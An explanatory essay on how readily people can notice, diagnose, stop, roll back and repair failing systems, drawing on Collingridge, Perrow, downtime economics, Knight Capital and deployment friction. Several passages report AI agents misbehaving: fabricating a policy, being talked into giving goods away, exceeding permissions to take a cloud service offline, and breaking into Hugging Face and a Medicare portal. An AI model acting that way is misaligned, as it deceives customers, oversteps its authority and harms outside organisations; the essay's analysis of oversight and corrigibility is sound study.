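# Human fixability: how the ability to inspect, repair and roll back systems limits AI failures

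## What it means for people to be able to fix a system

Human fixability is how readily people can notice, diagnose, stop, undo and repair a system's failure before the harm becomes permanent. The phrase is descriptive and is not a standard term. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers of technology discuss the same ability, or parts of it, as correctability, reversibility, recoverability and corrigibility. The idea applies to any machine or institution. It matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems now pay out money, delete files and answer customers on a company's behalf, and they make mistakes in these tasks.

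Suppose an online shop lets an AI assistant grant refunds. On Monday the shop installs a new version, and the assistant starts refunding orders that the returns policy excludes. Somebody has to *notice*. Wrong refunds look like right ones in the records, and customers seldom report money they were not owed, so the first sign may be that an accountant finds Thursday's totals odd. Staff then have to *diagnose* the fault, which may lie in the new version, an edited policy document, or a phrase that triggers refunds and that customers have shared with each other. They have to *stop* the failure, most simply by removing the assistant's ability to issue refunds, and *restore* what it damaged. They also have to *repair* the system so that the failure does not recur, for instance by adding a check of the order date before any payment. The order of these steps can vary. A shop that sees its refunds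 triple will probably switch them off before looking for the cause.

Stopping is easier if the shop has kept a manual fallback, a way for people to run a process without the automated system. In this case, the fallback is clerks who still know how to handle a refund. Restoring usually takes more than one tool. Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved version or state. It may restore last week's assistant within minutes, but it will not recover money that customers have spent. When people cannot exactly undo an effect, they can use compensation, an action that offsets it, such as refunding a customer whom a system has overcharged.

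Correction time runs from the start of a failure until people have noticed, diagnosed and stopped it, in this case from Monday to some point on Thursday. The blast radius is how many people, records or other systems one failure can reach. The shop could have kept it small with a staged release, giving the new version to a small share of users first and widening access only if no fault appeared. A staged release also slows the shop down, which is a form of deployment friction. Deployment friction is the time, cost and effort needed to put a system, or a change to it, into use. Repair friction is the time, cost and effort needed to correct a system already in use. A single rule can cause both, such as one that makes urgent fixes wait for the same approvals as new features.

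*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents from two public databases, including everyday failures of this kind. In one, an AI support agent at the coding-software company Cursor told customers that a login bug was caused by a single-device policy, which did not exist. In another, customers persuaded a Claude model running a vending business to give away items and cut prices to zero, and the business was broke within three weeks.

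Wang and colleagues identify four failure modes that can follow an error, and these roughly match the steps. The error may go undetected, like the fabricated research in an A$440,000 Deloitte report, which was discovered only after publication. People may see the error but have no time to act. They may try to stop the system, or to reach a human, without success. Or the people affected may find no effective remedy, as when a falsely defamatory answer from Microsoft's Copilot disappeared for three days and then came back.

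Diagnosis has no mode of its own in this scheme, perhaps because press reports seldom describe it, but it can be the hardest step. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) points out that an AI system that reports only that it has malfunctioned is easier to fix than one that gives misleading information. It also describes an experiment in which inexperienced users became better at correcting a simulated household robot's failure to reach an object when the robot explained that the object was too far away. But people must first notice a failure. *Agon* (2026), a paper on an autonomous research system, treats visibility as the most fundamental of its ways of classifying failures, because people can't judge how bad an invisible failure is or how to repair it.

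### The same model in two deployments

Fixability depends on the system, the people who run it and their surroundings. A second shop might use the same assistant but only let it draft refunds, with a clerk approving each batch. The same bad update would then produce many wrong drafts, but a clerk who spots them can throw them away before the shop pays out any money.

Wang and colleagues' central finding is that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much an agent does between one point of human involvement and the next, and that the people who deploy the agent set that amount. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept declaring its love to a journalist in 2023, he could close the window. When Amazon's coding agent Kiro, working with an engineer's elevated permissions, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours, the customers who lost the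 service had never dealt with the agent and had no way to stop it. The evidence is only suggestive, because Wang and colleagues compared reported incidents at low and high autonomy rather than running one model through one task in two set-ups. They also warn that their counts describe the public record and not how often such failures occur.

Even a good technical safeguard works only if somebody uses it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, recounts the death of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and caught his shirt in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button beside them, which anyone could have used without permission or expertise.

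Perez also had two language models from different laboratories code reports of AI harm, under a protocol fixed in advance, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents retained. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. Machine coding of news reports is imprecise, but the split suggests that a better off-switch would have helped in only some of these cases. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly lists unclear escalation paths and weak change control among the conditions that influence whether staff in ordinary workplaces detect and contain a technical fault.

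People can also lose the ability to fix a system when its use changes, even if its software stays the same. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes a self-driving car that responds to trouble by pulling over and waiting for instructions. This safeguard assumes that someone is in the car to notice the problem. If the operator starts using the car for deliveries, nobody is inside and the safeguard no longer works.

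### Reliability, robustness, reversibility and corrigibility

A reliable system is one that rarely fails. But a system that fails once in ten years can do more lasting harm than a drafting tool that deletes a paragraph every day, if nobody can recover from the failure. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that accidents also happen when every component works, because the components can interact in unsafe ways. People may therefore need to correct a system even if its parts rarely break down.

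Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbance, such as noisy data or a deliberate attack. More robust systems need repair less often, but robustness does not eliminate the need for it. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that an AI system trained to cope with a noisy environment may still have catastrophic failure modes that never appeared in training.

Restoring a system depends on reversibility, but reversibility achieves little alone. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a test of how AI agents recover from errors, gives the example of an agent that enables roaming on the wrong phone line and receives a success message. The setting may be easy to change back, but nothing prompts anyone to do so. Dokme and colleagues use "fixability" in a narrower sense, to mean whether any permitted sequence of actions could correct an error. Of 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks,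 they demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that none existed for 15, and could not settle the other 57. They note that an agent may still lack the information to find a demonstrated fix. *Agon* also uses the word narrowly, for whether a failure still needs a human to resolve it. Neither sense includes the organisation around the machine.

Corrigibility, in current AI research, is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. A system can be easy to stop without this disposition, as an escalator is. If a refund assistant accepts every correction but the shop keeps no logs, its mistakes will still go uncorrected when nobody notices them. The disposition becomes important once a system is capable enough to get around attempts to interrupt it, a capability Perez regards as the real novelty of AI agents. How to build the disposition is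 a separate subject.

### What oversight covers and what control covers

Policies on AI often use "human oversight" and "human control" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood reviewed how writers on management and on AI use the terms, found the usage muddled, and proposed a distinction. Control is operational and takes place before or during a system's operation to prevent failure. It includes programmed limits, shutdown procedures and requiring a human to approve each action. Oversight takes place after the event or at the level of policy and governance. It is meant to detect and remedy failures and to create incentives to do better next time.

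The five steps divide roughly into oversight and control. Noticing and diagnosing are oversight, which relies on logs, anomaly alerts and reviews. Stopping is control. Restoring is what Manheim and Homewood call remedial oversight, and their example is a bank that discovers a fraud in time to reverse the transaction. Repair needs both oversight and control, since reviewers decide that something must change, and the change itself, such as a new limit on refunds, is a control.

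Whether people are part of a system's control or oversee it depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory whose inspectors reject bad products. The inspectors are a built-in human control if the system is the whole factory, but they provide oversight with a remedy if the system is only the machine. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management and ask only that the documentation state it clearly.

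More importantly, control and oversight depend on each other. An alert prevents harm only if somebody can act on it, so preventive oversight always needs a control behind it. Control fails when harm arrives faster than a person can understand it and react. Remedial oversight can tolerate a slower response, but only where the bank or shop can still reverse the action or soften its effects. All of these depend on detecting the failure. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a crude measure where nothing better is available. A shop that monitors 90 per cent of its refunds, catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones among them and recovers 70 per cent of those has corrected about half of its errors, even though each rate is at least 70 per cent.

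### Collingridge on changing a technology late

One of the older foundations of this idea is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. He argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can still change the technology, and that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. In the early years the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough to justify changing it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

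Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time these harms were plain, change was hard. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that knowledge comes late because early technologies are still changing shape, and their effects become evident only as people deploy them, scale them up and build them into social and economic life. A technology also becomes harder to control as other technologies grow up around it, because changing it then means changing them too. The refund assistant could become hard to change within a year if the shop lets its clerks go and connects the warehouse to the assistant's decisions.

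Collingridge thought trying to predict better was hopeless and wanted decisions that stay correctable. He called a decision "highly corrigible" when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and the mistake imposes only small costs that they can soon remove. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that many later writers cite the dilemma but few engage with the rest of his work. His other strategies include keeping several technical options open, making performance less sensitive to error, and preferring many small units to a few large ones.

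Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that Collingridge has left himself no way to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could work out what monitoring it would cost either. The mistakes may turn out to be rare or trivial, and a less flexible path may be the reasonable choice in an urgent project such as the search for an AIDS treatment. Croy would settle for including some correctable options among those under development.

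Croy is right that not knowing what will fail doesn't tell us how much to spend on safeguards. But some ways to prepare for recovery require very little foresight. Dulac and colleagues observe that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. Saved earlier versions, activity logs and a working off-switch also help with failures that nobody has listed. His objection has more force against expensive safeguards aimed at a particular harm.

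### Perrow on systems without slack

The sociologist Charles Perrow considered a much shorter timescale than Collingridge, minutes rather than decades. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and it classifies systems by two properties. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a process has little spare time or slack. According to PSNet's *Normal Accidents* page, a short note on the book from a US patient-safety site, such a process has to finish within a certain period once it starts.

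*Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives a fuller list of how tightly and loosely coupled systems differ. In a tightly coupled system, people cannot delay or reorder steps, only one method reaches the goal, and the only buffers are those designers built in beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, reorder, substitute and improvise. A dam is tightly coupled, so when one component fails, nobody can isolate it and others fail too. A university is loosely coupled, so it can find another teacher for a class and delay or retract a mistaken decision.

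Perrow claimed that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that no amount of effort prevents. The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures, any of which the operators could have handled easily on its own. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half of the core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who came into the control room about two hours in had not seen what was happening. In terms of the five steps, the plant's alarms worked but diagnosis failed, while the process kept running. Williams and Yampolskiy expect AI to make such accidents more common, because systems become harder to understand as AI components take on a larger role in them.

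Perrow concluded that society should abandon, scale back or redesign the most dangerous of these systems. Dulac and colleagues think this is too pessimistic. They argue that redundancy was the only engineering remedy Perrow seriously considered. He was right that spare safety devices add complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium fitted to a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also loosen the coupling. Dulac and colleagues' main example is air traffic control, whose designers divided the sky into sectors with strictly limited handovers between them. Controllers also keep aircraft far enough apart that they can correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. Loosening the coupling makes a system less efficient, since tight coupling often lets it do more or work faster.

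## How much time a failure leaves for correction

The spacing between aircraft is one case of a condition that applies to any system. People can prevent permanent harm only if the correction time is shorter than the time until the harm becomes permanent:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to stop < time until the harm becomes permanent

Some failures have a single deadline for correction, such as the moment when two aircraft on a collision course would meet. When a shop issues a series of wrong refunds, each refund has its own deadline. The shop may easily reclaim a refund on the same day but have no hope of doing so a month later, so staff who are too late to recover Monday's refunds may still recover Wednesday's. Other failures leave no time for correction. If an assistant shows one customer another customer's address, staff can't undo the disclosure and can only keep the assistant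 from repeating it.

### What an hour of delay costs

Suppose the refund assistant works for a large shop and issues $30,000 an hour in wrong refunds. Staff notice after 4 hours, need 1 hour to find the cause and take 15 minutes to switch refunds off. The correction time is 5.25 hours, in which the shop pays out 5.25 × $30,000 = $157,500. If it can recover 80 per cent of that, its permanent loss is $31,500. If staff notice after 2 hours instead of 4, the correction time falls to 3.25 hours, the wrong refunds to $97,500 and the permanent loss to $19,500.

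An instant off-switch would reduce the permanent loss by only $1,500, because stopping was already quick. Switching refunds off first and looking for the cause afterwards would save $6,000, though customers with valid claims would have to wait. Recovering 90 per cent of the money instead of 80 would halve the loss to $15,750, even if staff worked no faster.

The example assumes that the money leaves at a steady rate and that the shop can recover the same share whenever it starts. In practice the share probably falls as customers spend the money, in which case noticing the failure early both reduces the amount that leaves and raises the share recovered. If noticing in 2 hours also raised the recovered share to 90 per cent, only $9,750 would remain unrecovered.

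In *A Simple Way to Estimate the Cost of Downtime* (2002), the computer scientist David Patterson proposed a way to calculate what computer outages cost. He argued that dependable systems may fail in the market if ordinary customers cannot work out what downtime costs them, because nobody can then justify the higher price. One of his reviewers remarked that the estimate only put common sense into symbols. Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, cites figures from around 2000 of $200,000 an hour for an internet service like Amazon and $6 million an hour for a stock brokerage.

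### Failing less often or recovering faster

Engineers use two averages to describe how a system fails and recovers. Mean time to failure, or MTTF, is how long it runs on average before it fails. Mean time to repair, or MTTR, is how long people then need on average to get it working again. MTTR covers more than correction time, which ends once people have stopped the failure. Patterson (2002), in *An Introduction to Dependability*, combines the two averages to give availability, the share of the time in which a system delivers the service it should:

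availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

A system that runs for an average of 1,000 hours between failures and takes an average of 10 hours to repair has an availability of 1,000 / 1,010, or 99.0 per cent. Cutting the average repair time to 1 hour raises availability to 1,000 / 1,001, or 99.9 per cent. Making the system fail ten times less often, with repairs still taking 10 hours, gives 10,000 / 10,010, which is the same availability, because availability depends only on the ratio of average running time to average repair time. Either improvement reduces downtime from about 87 hours a year to about 9.

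In *Embracing Failure*, Brown and Patterson (2001) argued that engineers, who had mostly tried to make failures rarer, should put their effort into recovery instead, because failures of hardware, software and people are inevitable. They called this approach recovery-oriented computing, and Patterson, Brown and colleagues described it at length in a 2002 Berkeley technical report. Fox, who worked on the project at Stanford, gives several reasons for it. Operator error accounted for more than half of the outages in the project's surveys, and better hardware does little to prevent it. Repair time is also much easier to check than time to failure. Disk makers quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years, which only the largest customers had enough disks to verify, whereas even slow database repairs took days at most.

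Several short failures may also do less damage than one long failure of the same total length. In April 2002, a 280-minute outage affected most of the services of the auction site eBay. Fox points out that a six-minute outage every week would have given eBay about the same availability over a year, but each outage would have affected far fewer users and probably none would have made the news.

The project built tools for different parts of the repair. Pinpoint shortened diagnosis by following customers' requests through a large web application and comparing the failed ones with the successful ones to find the faulty component. Another method restarted only the failing part of a system and whatever depended on it, which made recovery three to four times faster at a ground station for amateur satellites.

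The formula has two weaknesses when applied to AI systems. The first is that an assistant can keep running while it pays wrong refunds. Patterson defines a failure as behaviour that departs from the specification, so the failure should be timed from the first wrong refund. But a monitor that only checks whether the assistant responds would record the four unnoticed hours as good service.

The second, more serious weakness is that a system that fails ten times as often and recovers ten times as fast has the same availability, but ten times as many chances to do something that nobody can undo. When the harm is permanent immediately, as with a leaked address, quick repair does not make up for more frequent failures. When the harm builds slowly, quick repair can help more than the formula suggests, because people may prevent permanent harm altogether if they always finish the repair before the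 harm becomes permanent.

### Rare failures at high volume

An AI system may take thousands of actions a day, so even very rare errors add up. If each action has a probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance that *N* actions all go well is (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each action independently has a one in ten thousand chance of failure (*p* = 0.0001), the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 actions is 63 per cent. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, apply this calculation to actions that contribute to an irreversible loss. They argue that organisations often mistake a low error rate for a low overall risk, even though the overall risk rises with the number of actions. Their paper is theoretical and has no data on the value of *p* for any real system.

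If people catch and reverse 99 per cent of failures before the harm becomes permanent, the probability that an action does lasting harm falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million. The chance of at least one lasting failure in 10,000 actions is then about 1 per cent, compared with 63 per cent without correction. Over a million actions, however, the chance rises to 63 per cent again, and people would have to catch and reverse 99.99 per cent of failures to bring it back down to 1 per cent.

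These figures are correct only if failures are independent, meaning that one wrong refund doesn't make another more likely. That is doubtful for an AI system, since all 10,000 actions may come from one model with one set of instructions. Suppose the assistant works perfectly on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day a faulty update makes 1 per cent of its 10,000 actions wrong. Its long-run error rate is still one in ten thousand. Failures occur on fewer days than if they were independent, only 1 per cent of them, but each of those days brings about 100 failures, which is far more than independence would produce.

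The 99 per cent catch rate rests on a similar assumption, that the reviewer will catch the faulty update's wrong refunds as reliably as the usual ones. A reviewer may catch every common kind of wrong refund but always miss one rare kind. If the update produces 100 of the rare kind, the reviewer will miss them all. A reviewer who can spot every kind but is used to about one wrong refund a day may still not keep up with 100 in an afternoon.

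Patterson gives the same warning about hardware. Manufacturers calculate a disk's mean time to failure assuming that it wasn't damaged in shipping and runs at a normal temperature. But shipping problems cause as many as half of disk failures, and one broken fan can shorten the life of the parts around it. Shu and Wei's independence assumption is weaker than it first appears, because it applies only given the state of the system. Their formula can therefore account for a bad update that raises the risk of every action at once, but not if someone uses a single average error rate.

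### Williams and Yampolskiy's four indicators

Good records let an organization measure how long it takes to notice and stop a failure, but a new system has none. Williams and Yampolskiy's framework, which is meant for use before anything has gone wrong, includes four rough indicators of whether operators could intervene in time. They applied these indicators to several systems, including the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that users manipulated into producing hate speech.

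| Indicator | Meaning | Scale | Tay | Roomba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time delay | How long the AI takes to have a significant effect on whatever it controls | Order of magnitude: seconds, minutes, hours and so on | Seconds | Seconds |
| Observability | How well people can see the system's internal state | 0 (a complete black box) to 5 (trivial to understand) | 1 | 3 |
| Human attention | How much an operator monitors the system when nothing seems wrong | Monitoring per day, or the time between checks | Minutes | Weeks |
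| Correctability | How easily an operator can manage an incident | 0 (impossible) to 5 (trivial) | 2 | 5 |

Time delay roughly corresponds to the time available in the condition, and the other three indicators influence how long people take to notice, diagnose and stop a failure. The match is not exact because time delay ends when the AI's output has an effect, which may be before the effect becomes permanent. For example, a tweet is public within seconds, but its owner can still delete it. How much harm remains depends on how many people have read or copied it by then.

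Microsoft's chatbot Tay left little time to correct a failure and was hard to monitor. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend adding oversight to any such system unless its effects are trivial, and they suggest that a person should have checked each of Tay's tweets before it went out. They think Microsoft's operators were probably watching all the time but could not have read every comment. Tay had scripted replies for controversial topics, but they did not prevent it from posting hate speech.

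The Roomba also acts within seconds, and its owner may ignore it for weeks. This matters little because the owner can reset the robot or vacuum by hand, and the worst damage is likely to be a few hundred dollars. Still, Williams and Yampolskiy note that if the robot picks up a ring, nobody may find out until much later, so they suggest warning owners to look in the bag when something small goes missing.

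The scores depend heavily on judgement, and two people could reasonably give different ones. Williams and Yampolskiy admit that Tay's observability is hard to assess without information from inside Microsoft. Their score of 2 for correctability is also odd. They define correctability as high when people can turn an AI off without disrupting anything, and they note that turning Tay off caused no practical problems because it was only a demonstration. By that definition the score should have been 4 or 5. Perhaps the 2 reflects the damage to Microsoft's reputation, which turning Tay off could not repair, but then the indicator combines how easily a system can be stopped with how well its damage can be undone. There is also no rule for combining the four indicators. They work best as a list of questions to ask before release.

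### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

Williams and Yampolskiy give automated stock trading as an example of a dangerously short delay, since it can go from apparent normality to catastrophe before operators realise something is wrong. It is also tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Knight Capital, an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had such a failure on 1 August 2012. Its software was ordinary automation, not AI, but few cases show each step of a correction so clearly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the morning's events in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

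Knight's router took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the markets. The firm had written new code so that customers could join a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was starting that day. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers, and no second person checked. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so when flagged orders reached the eighth server, they started the old function. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the function afterwards. The server therefore kept sending orders long after it had filled the originals. Patterson would call this seven-year-old defect a latent fault, meaning one that has no effect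 until somebody invokes the code.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10 million per minute of correction time, although the loss may not have built up evenly.

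Knight's staff could have noticed the problem before the loss began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", and trading did not open until 9:30. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. Once the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account collected trades from several sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight's systems did not stop orders when the account exceeded it. The main risk monitor did not display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

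Knight's staff noticed a problem and tried to find and fix the fault while the router went on trading. In the refund example, switching the system off before diagnosing the fault saved an hour. Knight had no procedure for responding to such an incident, and the SEC concluded that the firm's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

One of their attempts made the failure worse. They rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working correctly, which must have seemed the obvious response to a sudden failure on the morning of a new release. But the earlier version also contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it, so more servers began to do what the eighth had been doing.

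The harm from a failure equals its rate multiplied by time only if the rate stays fixed while people work on the fault. At Knight, the attempted correction increased the rate. An earlier version is safe to return to only if it still works with everything that has changed around it, and staff who haven't finished diagnosing the fault may not know whether it does. Knight's staff would not have needed to know this to disconnect the router.

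The SEC also thought modest preparation could have prevented the failure. A second person checking the installation could have found the missed server. Knight had copied the code to the servers in stages over several days, but this gave less protection than a staged release to a few customers would have, because the exchange's programme did not start until 1 August. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

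### Two intrusions by AI agents in 2026

At Knight, the people who saw the trades also ran the router. When an AI agent acts over the internet, the organisation affected by a failure may have no connection with the one running the agent, and each has to notice the failure separately. Two cases from 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, show how far apart the two discoveries can be. One involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the other a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

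| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI noticed | 19 July | August |
| OpenAI told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | By 24 September, by the Australian government |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the company's first suspicion to 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next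 day and took its first containment measures that day.

The correction time depends on whose systems are being corrected. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own infrastructure within about two days, without fully diagnosing it. OpenAI, which could act on the agents themselves, started to contain them a week later.

The delay in the Medicare case was much longer. OpenAI found the June intrusion during a review in August, at least six weeks after it happened. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, 84 days after the agent's first access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency reported the breach to the national cyber security centre five days later. OpenAI attributed the time between discovery and notification to "validating and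 investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government had made the case public by 24 September, the date of Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

How soon an affected organisation learns of an intrusion can depend on how quickly someone else checks their own logs and decides to notify it. If nobody at Services Australia had noticed the intrusion independently, the agency's staff could not have begun to diagnose it for twelve weeks, however quickly they worked afterwards. Two incidents at one company are not enough to establish how long such intrusions usually go unnoticed, and undiscovered ones are missing from the record. The dates also do not measure how much harm each intrusion did.

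## How friction in deployment gives people time

People have more time to correct a failure if they work faster or if the system spreads slowly. One argument is that slow deployment has protected people, though nobody designed it to. Changing an important system used to take a lot of time and money, so each change spread slowly and faults came to light while few people depended on it. Software removed much of that delay and AI is removing more, so people are losing this protection.

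Slow installation can limit how many customers receive a faulty system before anyone notices the fault. Suppose a refund assistant has a fault that goes unnoticed for 30 days because shops check their accounts once a month. If the supplier installs the assistant by hand in 10 shops a day, about 300 shops will have it when somebody finds the fault. If it switches the assistant on over the internet for 10,000 shops on the first day, all 10,000 will have it.

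A slow rollout helps less at first when a fault is rare and appears in proportion to use. Suppose the assistant goes badly wrong once in every 10,000 days of use, added up across all shops. The slow supplier reaches that total after about 45 days, when it has 450 shops, and the fast supplier reaches it on the first day, with 10,000. In both cases, about one shop has suffered by then. The slow rollout helps more while people are correcting the fault. If that takes two days, the 450 shops will probably see no further case, but the 10,000 shops can expect two more.

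Slow deployment helps only if somebody is looking for faults while the system spreads. The defect in Knight Capital's router went unnoticed for seven years because nobody tested the old code. Some faults also appear only when many copies of a system interact, and slow deployment just delays their discovery.

### Where friction comes from

Friction can be physical, financial, organisational or legal. It may be a side effect of something else, or somebody may have added it deliberately to slow people down.

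| Source | Incidental friction | Deliberate friction |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A supplier has to deliver software and install it on each machine | A town builds speed bumps on a residential street |
| Financial | A large program takes a team of engineers months of paid work | A government taxes every trade to discourage high-speed trading |
| Organisational | A factory has to rearrange its floor before electric motors pay off | A firm has a second person check each installation |
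| Legal | A privacy law keeps a hospital from sharing records with a developer | A regulator has to approve a medical device before doctors use it |

Nobody defends incidental friction, because nobody created it for a purpose. When cloud computing ended the need to install software on each machine, nobody had to argue that the delay was useless. Removing deliberate friction at least requires a decision, though often a small one. Shu and Wei describe how an organisation might first automate recommendations, then low-risk actions, and later let the system use more tools, handle exceptions and retry failed actions by itself. Each step brings a clear saving, but the loss of control is too diffuse for anyone to object to. Shu and Wei give no example of an organisation that went through the whole sequence, but each step is familiar enough.

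### Effort and importance in software

Incidental friction sometimes protected the most important systems. SIGOPS's *Slow Software* (2026), an essay from a professional group of operating-systems researchers, describes how this worked for the software that other software runs on. Engineers had to wait for new hardware, and somebody had to deliver and install each update, or restart or replace the whole system. Programmers wrote in low-level languages such as assembly or C, which made large systems slow to build. As a result, people generally took longer to change a system if more programs relied on it, and spent more time making sure it would not fail if a failure would do widespread damage.

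Over the last twenty years, companies have removed these barriers one by one. They build data centres faster, update cloud software at least weekly, and now use AI to write the code. The essay criticises programmers for treating network routing and operating systems like any other software, and changing them without understanding what depends on them.

Its example is a program that runs on many computers and keeps its data in a shared storage system. These systems often make only limited guarantees about when one computer will see what another has written, and the documentation may describe these guarantees badly. An AI model that has not seen the storage system's code may rewrite part of the program to rely on a stronger guarantee than the real one. The programmer can easily overlook this mistake, which becomes obvious only when something breaks and takes down many other services.

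The SIGOPS essay, by a writer who has spent the past decade making computer systems faster, proposes slowing down only some software development. AI can quickly write prototypes, test scripts and other code that does little damage when it fails. But for critical infrastructure, the essay argues that effort should again rise with the number of programs that depend on a system and the damage a failure would do. Programming tools could show which code needs more thought, and perhaps put artificial barriers in front of it. The essay does not specify these barriers.

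It also describes a similar loss in research. When prototypes were hard to build, researchers had to think about whether an idea was good before building one. Now that prototypes are easy to build, conferences receive large numbers of poorly considered submissions, and reviewers have to do that thinking instead. Making something easier to produce can therefore create more work for the people who check it.

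The essay gives no figures for its claim that wide-reaching failures have become more frequent. Effort also matched importance only loosely in the past. Knight's router handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, yet the firm changed it without a second check, years before AI could write such code.

The number of dependent programs also isn't always a good guide to how dangerous a program is. Workshop slides from Essence of Software list Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose developers left a database key where any visitor could find it. The mistake exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million API keys, the credentials that programs use to get into other services. Moltbook was a new website, and presumably little other software relied on it. The damage it could do would have been a more useful measure, but somebody would have had to estimate that before the launch.

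### Why AI may still spread slowly where mistakes are costly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of the friction remains. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and people adopting those products. A company can release a product to everyone in a day, but people still need time to change how they work and to learn what can go wrong.

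Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none appeared to use transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this lag to safety, because more complex models are harder to test for every situation they will encounter.

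A tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, illustrates the difficulty. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. In old records, a prescription was partly a sign that the doctor already suspected sepsis. But a warning is useful only before the doctor has acted, when there is no prescription yet.

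The example supports caution, but it also shows the limits of friction, since hospitals were already using the tool when it performed so badly. At best, slow adoption kept down the number of hospitals using it while people learned of the fault.

Self-driving cars are a better example of useful slowness. As the cars improve, they can drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data for the next improvement. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours. The cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the one before, so their developers in effect carried out a staged release.

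Law also slows deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, and predict that AI will continue to spread slowly in work where mistakes have serious consequences. They expect organisations to adapt slowly elsewhere too. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners rearranged the buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

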